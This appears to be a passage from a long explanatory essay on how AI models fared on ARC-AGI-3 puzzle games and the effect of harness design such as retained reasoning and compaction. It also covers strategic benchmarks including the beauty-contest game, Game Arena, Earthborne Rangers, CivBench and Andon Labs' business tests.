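The foundation changed two parts of this formula in April 2026, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The baseline had been the second-best person's result on each level. But in at least one level, the fewest possible moves depended on a lucky early choice, so the foundation changed the baseline to the median result among people who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game.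 (The formula in the technical report squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%.) Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation dropped any that fewer than two of them completed. In its table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended with the game complete. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same players' records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

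Scores can therefore be compared with two human standards. A score of 48% would match the average tester on the public games, while 100% requires completing every level as efficiently as the median person who completed it. The average person would probably score below 48% on the private games, because the foundation made them harder.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

At launch, every leading model scored close to zero on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test models through their developers' online services. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively.

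To find out why, ARC Prize went through 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the public games. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what a key did but not why it mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to reproduce the pattern in the corner, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

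The models also mistook the games for others from their training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Both models explained the games in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several others, then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

Completing a level could also leave a model with a false idea of how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite this mistake, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on the targets. It scored 2.04% for the game. Since the first of seven levels is worth 1/28 of the total, this score implies a human baseline of about 28 moves for that level, so the model completed it fairly efficiently despite misunderstanding how it worked.

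Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then switched between theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Card sorting shows much the same split, with some players keeping a rule that has stopped working and others never settling on one. However, card sorters can choose among number, colour and shape, while ARC-AGI-3 players also have to come up with the possible rules.

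ARC Prize partly acknowledges a weakness in the analysis. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the evidence about its reasoning comes from a separate setup that prompted it to describe its ideas more explicitly. The harness in the normal test also discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. A model that has to reinterpret the game every turn could easily keep switching between theories of what kind of game it is, which would look like an inability to commit to one. Opus 4.7's persistence with wrong theories is harder to explain this way.

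### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI took up the problem in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. The model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and completed the game Pokémon FireRed, so its developers were surprised that it struggled with simple two-dimensional puzzles.

In the official harness, Sol's history kept the short notes from its replies but not its private reasoning, and was limited to 175,000 characters. A text copy of a board needs at least one character for each of its 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 boards. In a game of several hundred moves, Sol would have lost the record of the experiments from which it had learned the controls.

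OpenAI reran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, which let Sol keep its earlier thinking and a summary of its oldest moves. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI reports that Sol followed more coherent strategies and thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

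The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so the lost information must account for much of the original failure. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so how much each contributed is unknown. Even with better record-keeping, Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

The result helps to explain how a model can have a near-perfect digit span and still play an unfamiliar game badly. The list in a digit-span test contains everything the model needs, whereas much of what it needs in an unfamiliar game never appears on the board. Suppose a model suspects that a key moves the mirror line and not the piece, and presses it twice to check. The boards record only what moved, so a model that can copy them perfectly may still have no record of what it was testing, which explanations it had already ruled out or what it intended to do next.

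This differs in one respect from the hangman experiments, where a model that had lost its reasoning could not recover its secret word from the conversation. Here, the model can infer the game's rules again from the old moves, as long as those are still in the context window. Doing so on every turn uses many tokens, which is consistent with the large token saving, and the model could reach a different conclusion each time.

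The summaries that compaction produces leave things out. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it acknowledged that each round of compaction can drop details such as why an attempted repair to a program failed. It therefore introduced an experimental feature in its coding tool, Codex. The feature lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the old windows for anything the notes omit.

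### From 7.8% to 100%

Scores rose quickly over the second half of 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and completed five public games that no model had finished before. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

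The table combines launch figures from the technical report with later figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. All scores are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
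| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's own list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Fable 5.2's score there is 97.7%, which must come from the adapter if Faisal's 81.2% for the Standard harness is right. Which model leads also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads when models have to rely on their visible notes, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads when they can keep their reasoning.

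Many smaller or cheaper models released in the autumn still score very low. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, got 2.6% in November, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Inferring a rule from examples already chosen for it is evidently much easier for such a model than finding out what to look at.

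GPT-6 Astra's score also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Standard harness, it fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 17.5% at the lowest setting that included private reasoning. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A model that keeps its conclusions apparently needs much less reasoning on each move. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with private reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the lowest setting that included it, possibly because it then reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

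Constantin (2026) emphasizes the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% partly supports this, but retained reasoning and compaction had brought Sol to only 38.3% on the easier public games. With the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's. A nearly perfect score therefore required both the adapter and a much better model.

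### Playing in fewer moves than people

At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. ARC Prize concludes that, by its measure of action efficiency, Astra surpassed people.

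The leading models tended to fail while they misunderstood a game, but once they understood it, they played about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, the foundation had expected that AI systems would still need far more exploration than people do to finish a game.

The comparison favours a player who thinks a lot between moves. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they finished, so they probably had more reason to be quick than to save moves. A person can also easily find out what a key does by trying it, while a model can use thousands of tokens deciding whether the test is worth a move. Action efficiency measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computation, and Astra needed less experience. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

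In its notes, Astra reduced the picture to a compact code that listed the objects, their positions, the rules and the remaining steps of its plan. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured parts. Another recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

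These notes preserve what Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had failed to form or retain. A note on what a key does and how that helps with the goal connects the observation to the plan, so the model can act on it without looking at the picture again. In psychological terms, Astra was storing the contents of its working memory externally. This was still a real achievement, because the model had to decide what was worth recording, but it depended little on the total amount of text the model could hold.

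### Notes, files and programs

Other harnesses also let the model write and run programs, and ARC Prize tested Astra in one called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, and wrote a tool to check its predictions against what happened on the board. People in the human study had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

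Schema, the harness that has an agent write a program imitating the game, had already shown in July how much this can help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues divide the work into two problems in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as which of them form an object and which properties to track. It then writes a rule for how each action changes those objects and tests the rule against everything that has happened so far. When a prediction fails, it revises the program.

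GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, far above the 38.3% it had reached with retained reasoning and compaction. Writing a program tests the model's understanding more strictly than writing a note, because a program makes exact predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If the model believed that a click teleported its character, it would discover the mistake as soon as the program predicted the wrong board. The 95.35% score is somewhat inflated, however, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

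Written records can also help a much cheaper system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's 2026 competition that ran without internet access on a single graphics card, using a compressed version of the open Chinese model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tested its ideas with short bursts of moves, then recorded confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remained available when its context window filled up. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open Chinese model, had scored only 5.8% in ARC Prize's October tests, though the two results come from different setups and games.

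The list of ruled-out hypotheses is especially relevant to the failures of the spring, because an agent without one can keep returning to an idea it has already disproved. But Frieder also changed the model's training and compressed it in several ways, and attributes the result to many choices working together, so the result can't be credited to the files alone.

Faisal reports that a group called Tufa Labs won this part of the competition with a score of 72.56%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a research paper in which they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

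### The case for the standard harness

ARC Prize has several reasons for testing these models without retained reasoning, even if people normally use them with it.

The most practical reason for using a minimal interface is that it makes models easier to compare, because each developer's service manages long conversations differently and a minimal interface treats them all alike. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize gave this answer to OpenAI's experiment in July. The interface's neutrality became part of the dispute, which centered on whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features of Anthropic's.

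The foundation also worries that a harness can contain its designers' own solutions. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. A score from such a harness partly measures how well the designers anticipated the games, while ARC Prize wants to know how a model copes with games that nobody has prepared it for.

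This is a good argument against harnesses with game-specific instructions, but it hardly applies to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI built for ordinary conversations and programming. The foundation predicted in its own technical report that the best general ideas from harness research would become part of developers' services, as step-by-step reasoning had, and the adapter is arguably an example of this.

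Finally, ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is itself a fair test of memory. It gives the model everything it needs to solve each game, and the prompt states that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. Sol could have written down its plans but wrote only brief notes. On this view, a sufficiently general system should infer that its private reasoning will be lost and record whatever matters. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can do this rather well.

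That seems right, but people in the human study did not lose their train of thought after each move, so the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human baseline. A model may score low on the Standard harness because it is poor at the game or because it is poor at keeping notes under an unusual restriction, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Poor note-keeping is probably the problem for a model with a large gap between its two scores, such as Gemini 4 Argon.

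### Could the models have practised?

A game is unfamiliar only if the model has not trained on others like it. The technical report argues that models had trained on so many puzzles resembling the two earlier ARC-AGI tests that they could score highly without much adaptation. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. To make it harder to train for ARC-AGI-3 in this way, the foundation kept 110 of the games private and gave them mechanics that have little in common with those of the public games.

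A developer could still build thousands of small games in the same general style and train a model to explore them. The Decoder describes some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though the results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

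Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning. Performance on a puzzle with familiar mechanics may be weak evidence of how a model handles novelty. The evidence also concerns Opus 5, which scored 30%, not the models that later came close to 100%. Even if those models did practise on similar games, they still had to discover the rules of each private game while playing it. Such practice would, however, put in doubt whether they could do the same in a setting that does not look like a grid puzzle.

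### Commercial video games

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) tests models on a wider range of games, adapted from 100 popular ones on Apple's App Store and Steam. A language model wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and requested corrections until it worked. Then 106 people each played ten of the games, spending two minutes on each.

Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games. Since the models were too slow to play in real time, the software paused the game every second to get the model's key presses for the next second. Each prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and moves, and a scratchpad that the model could update.

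The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long to play. Ying and colleagues summarise the result as less than 10% of the human average on most games, but scores varied widely. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models made almost no progress and scored below 1% of the human median. On most of the others, they scored 10% to 30%, and on a few easy games they beat the median person. The 8.5% average is a geometric mean, which very low scores reduce sharply. A model that matched the human median on half the games and got the minimum score of 1% on the rest would average only 10%.

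The researchers also rated how much each game relied on seven abilities. The models did worst on games that relied heavily on memory, planning and learning how the game world works. Their scores on games that needed little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games, were about the same as their overall average, so slow reactions do not seem to be the main reason for their low scores.

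Memory was a weakness for the models in AI GameStore, even though such systems can repeat 50 digits without error. The models had to choose what to put on the scratchpad from a stream of screenshots, without knowing what would matter later. This is closer to the Standard harness than to a digit-span test, and the study did not include a condition with retained reasoning. Its results are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 handled new games badly in this setup, but much weaker evidence about the GPT-6 models or Fable 5.2, which it did not test.

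AI GameStore describes the game in the prompt, which makes it easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one way. It is harder in others because the action continues during each second of play, the graphics are more complicated, and some games require physical or social reasoning. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not guarantee a high score on AI GameStore.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

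ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's result a clear step up in what leading models can do, but does not claim that Astra meets this definition.

Its main reason is that the games are narrow. Their mechanics are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal that the player either reaches or doesn't. A player can test a theory by pressing a key and trust the result. Few real tasks are like this. Someone who changes a product's price can't reset the market and try again, and often has to decide what would count as success.

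ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it has always described its tests as a series that changes as models improve. These statements weaken the possible objection that the foundation is moving the target now that models have hit it. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not only the discovery of a designer's rules.

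## Strategy against opponents and over long horizons

Rivals and markets are harder to predict than the deterministic games of ARC-AGI-3. A seller has to predict what a buyer will accept, and a company that pays for research this year may not learn for several years whether it spent the money well. Predicting other people and planning far ahead are separate demands. A one-move game can depend entirely on predicting other people, and a farmer deciding how much grain to keep for seed has no opponent but must give up food now for a later harvest.

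Language models do fairly well in short games of prediction. Their results over long horizons were poor until mid-2026 and have improved since, though not everywhere.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the game economists call a beauty contest, several players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name comes from a 1936 passage by John Maynard Keynes, which *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes. Keynes compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice was closest to the average, so a reader who wanted to win had to ignore her own taste and work out what the others would expect each other to choose.

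If everyone guesses at random, the average will be about 50, so a player who expects this should guess 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and one who expects 22 should guess 15. After *k* steps of this reasoning, the guess is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which is about 10 after four steps and less than 1 after ten. The sequence approaches 0, the game's Nash equilibrium. If everyone guesses 0, no player can do better by changing their number.

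Zero is still a bad guess against real people. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people's guesses averaged 36.73, so the target, two thirds of that, was about 24.5. A player who stopped after two steps of reasoning, at 22, would have come close. To win, a player has to judge how far the others will reason and then go one step further.

Dolan reported in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (February 2026) that language models reason further than people in this game. The underlying paper is *Strategizing with AI*, by Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov, in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. The researchers took 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments with people and gave each one 50 times to five models (Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o), for a total of 4,000 answers.

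| Target | Average human guess | Target if everyone guesses like these people | Average model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the average | 36.73 | 24.5 | 2.80 to 22.24 |
| Half of the average | about 27 | about 13.5 | Llama 2.00, Claude 12.72 |

The models' lower guesses suggest that they took more steps of reasoning, but don't show that they played better. When the target was half the average, Claude's typical guess would have been less than one away from the winning number in a group like Nagel's. Llama's typical guess was closer to the equilibrium but would have been more than 11 away from the winning number.

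The models did adjust their guesses when given a reason to. Claude and GPT-4o guessed much higher when the target depended on the largest guess instead of the average, as people do. All the models guessed higher when prompted to act as someone who was angry or who reasons less carefully. So they seem able to represent a less careful player, and may guess too low in the standard game because they assume their opponents reason as far as they do.

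With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess. If the guesses are *x* and *y*, and *x* is lower, the average is (*x* + *y*)/2 and the target is (*x* + *y*)/3. The target is below the halfway point between the guesses, so it is always closer to *x*. The lower number therefore wins, and a player who picks 0 can't lose. The models picked low numbers in this version too, but none of them gave this argument in its written reasoning. They seem to have treated the game like the version with a crowd. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which has solved an open problem in mathematics, would probably find the argument easily.

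A direct test of prediction would score a model against guesses that real people made. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with records from MobLab, an online platform for economic games, where people guess over several rounds and learn after each one only whether they won. According to that paper, most earlier studies of strategy had language models play each other. The best guess may also change once people know that a machine is playing. People expect language models to play rationally, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). That experiment paid £3 to the winner of each three-player game, whereas Alekseenko and colleagues' models had nothing at stake.

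### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Longer games combine prediction with planning. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science competition platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play such games against each other. It began with chess, in which both players can see everything, and in February 2026 it added poker and Werewolf, in which some information is hidden. In poker, a player has to infer an opponent's cards from the bets and decide how much to risk on that inference. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves, so the werewolves need to lie convincingly and the villagers need to detect the lies.

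Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf on 2 February. In Werewolf, they detected mismatches between a player's public claims and votes, and used these to win over teammates. The top eight poker models began a one-on-one Texas hold'em tournament the same day, with the final due two days later. Kelly calls Game Arena independent, although Google owns it and makes both Gemini models.

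Game Arena does not compare models with people. Its chess ratings rise when a model beats other models, so first place shows only that the other models are worse. *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026), which lists results from July, does compare models with people and describes even the best models as playing at novice level. It scores how well a model keeps track of the board, based on errors such as moving one piece through another. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 0.764. The benchmark gives people a score of about 1.0 on the grounds that anyone who has learned the rules avoids these errors, but that figure seems to be assumed rather than measured.

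Fable 5's score is surprising because it solved every board in Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle test. But a sliding puzzle is much easier to track, since only one tile moves at a time and no opponent moves in between. The chess list predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Programs built for one game

None of this applies to computers in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kelly describes the chess program Stockfish as a specialised calculator that evaluates millions of positions per second, whereas a language model narrows the options by recognising patterns. Allen and McDonald note in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) that AI systems have also surpassed human experts at Go and StarCraft II, after training on millions of games with clear winners and losers.

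That method needs a game that a program can play millions of times. A company deciding whether to enter a new market gets one attempt and may never find out whether another choice would have been better. A Go program also can't read the rules of a different game and start playing. The claim that AI is weak at strategy therefore applies to language models facing a problem that nobody has trained them for.

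In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2025) gave a language model playing StarCraft II one memory module for past experiences and another for the current situation. It could then compete with the game's built-in opponent at difficulty level 6, up from level 5 for its predecessor. Wu and Hu did not report how well people do at that level.

Some systems, such as Meta's Cicero (2022), combine a language model with a separate component for strategic reasoning. Cicero played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level.

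### Learning a board game through practice

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised how to win such an obscure game. In the segment Epoch uses, a player can complete up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

A model normally plays the board game ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count, so a good player should use the first eight to experiment. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved, even over 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives one expert achieved.

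The main tactical problem was fatigue. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Creatures and obstacles that the player ignores cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula in which the player also uses up one card per round:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*)

where *f* is the average fatigue per round. An expert keeps *f* at about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 that come from random play at 3.5. Dealing with a creature costs resources immediately but makes the day longer. The models often went straight for an objective instead.

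The models also experimented very little. Epoch roughly counted 32 types of deck, and the best may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. Giving the models a strategy guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch considered modest for something close to an answer sheet. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

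Epoch then ran the human comparison between 15 July and 15 August, paying 15 people $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to play through a similar text interface with the same ten playthroughs. They could stop early if they named their two scored games in advance. Two dropped out, leaving 13. The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game, so they are not a sample of ordinary beginners.

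The results changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best one. Astra had discovered how to exploit a card that avoids much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it from later runs to measure more than the discovery of one trick. Astra's published score comes from runs without the card.

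To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do its best immediately. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setup, and other leading models had gained two or three. For people, Epoch compares the first two playthroughs with the last two. This may exaggerate their learning, because people knew the early games did not count.

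Keeping more raw history did not always help. In August, Epoch compared compaction, or condensing a model's history, at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's context window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, with earlier compaction, which suggests that a model that can copy every earlier turn may still play better from a good summary. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with earlier compaction.

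### Investing in a new technology

Allen and McDonald tested how models handle a much slower trade-off, using the Back Bay Battery simulation, a teaching exercise in which the player manages a battery company for eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new type the rest. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. Sales of the new battery could grow rapidly, but only after several years of research, and the research budget is too small to pay for everything.

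Each year, the model received the company's figures and market news and replied with 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research spending. The researchers scored each run as

score = (*P* + *R* + *E*) / 3

where *P* is total profit, *E* is revenue from the new battery in the final year, and *R* is all other revenue. They scaled each part so that the worst run in the data got 0 and the best got 1. A player who ignores the new battery therefore gets almost nothing for *E* and can score at most about two thirds, however profitable the old business is.

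The study compared 34 models with the first attempts of 249 business students. Of the 21 leading commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below it. These five made high profits but earned little from the new battery. GPT-5's explanation of one decision described a pause in research on the battery "due to long lead times", a delay that a player has to accept for later growth.

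Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in newer models, but release dates do not explain it well. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and they fell on opposite sides of the student average. The split seems to be more between lighter models and the most powerful ones.

Misunderstanding the goal explains only a small part of the low scores of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original instructions did not specify whether to aim for profit or growth, and GPT-5 made a lot of profit, so it arguably played well by that standard. But when the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, these three improved only slightly and still did worse than the lighter models had with the original instructions. The same change made o3-mini much worse, because it spent too much on the new battery and was fired for its losses. The main pattern remained when the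 researchers removed the risk of being fired.

The researchers also disguised the exercise because it is well known in business schools. When they asked six models how to win the original, Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed advice that matched public teaching materials. None gave useful advice about the disguised version, "EnergyCo", so the scores probably reflect reasoning more than recall.

Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the students are an imperfect comparison. They were taking a course on this kind of dilemma, which probably prepared them to invest in the new battery. They also did the exercise unsupervised, and some in the later years may have used AI despite instructions not to.

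### Failing to notice a rival

In Civilization VI, a player builds a civilisation over 300 or more turns and can win in six ways, including science, religion, culture and conquest. A rival can therefore be close to winning while the player is ahead in everything else. Liam Wilkinson, who built a system that lets language models play the game through text, describes such a case in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026).

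The agent had the best trade network on the map and was approaching a diplomatic victory. French culture had spread to every city over about a hundred turns, and the agent recognised the threat too late to stop it peacefully. It built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

Wilkinson attributes such failures to what he calls the sensorium effect. A human player sees the map, notifications and army movements without asking for them. The agent sees only the answers to its queries, so it misses any threat it does not ask about. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the agent concentrated on science, even though the agent had a tool for tracking religion and instructions to use it.

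Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, measured how common this is in 23 full games played by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three, all through science and all in the easier of the two scenarios. The models had all been given the same written advice to check every 20 turns how close each civilisation was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winner's progress at least 20 turns before the end. In eight, the model did not check at all during the last 20 turns. The study doesn't establish that an earlier warning would have saved any of these games.

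The models also often failed to carry out plans they had written in their diaries, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues gave each plan one point if the model carried it out within ten turns and half a point if it did so partially, then averaged the scores. The three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66%. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the combined score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the unfinished plans were not just late. The models may have sensibly abandoned some plans, which the measure cannot distinguish from forgetting them.

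No people played under the same conditions, and neither did a simple scripted program. The comparison would be interesting, because a person who had to request every piece of information as text might also overlook France. (Another test, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), also called *CivBench*, uses Civilization V and scores progress during the game.)

### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with vending machines. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated machine for a year and has to deal with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's average, though this is not a recorded human result.

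Real businesses have produced mixed results. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year of running a real vending machine in Anthropic's office, AI had reached a point where he doubted humans could do much better. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where, within a month of opening, a Gemini agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. If so, part of this strategic failure was a memory failure that a record of past orders could have prevented.

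In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the newest models had to invent businesses and run them for profit. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each model started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and web hosting for each. The agents could not contact strangers to find customers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

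| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models, so an owner who did nothing would have done better than any of them. Fable sold mainly energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day, but spent heavily on advertising. Astra ranked first because it lost the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away.

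Andon did not have people run businesses under the same rules, so the results cannot show that people would have done better. The closest human comparison is the share of advertising clicks that led to a purchase, which Faisal puts at 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales and, at the same average price, $1,640 in revenue. Its five businesses would still have lost about $70 in total, even without counting the cost of filling the extra orders. The 4% figure probably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, which a three-day-old website does not have.

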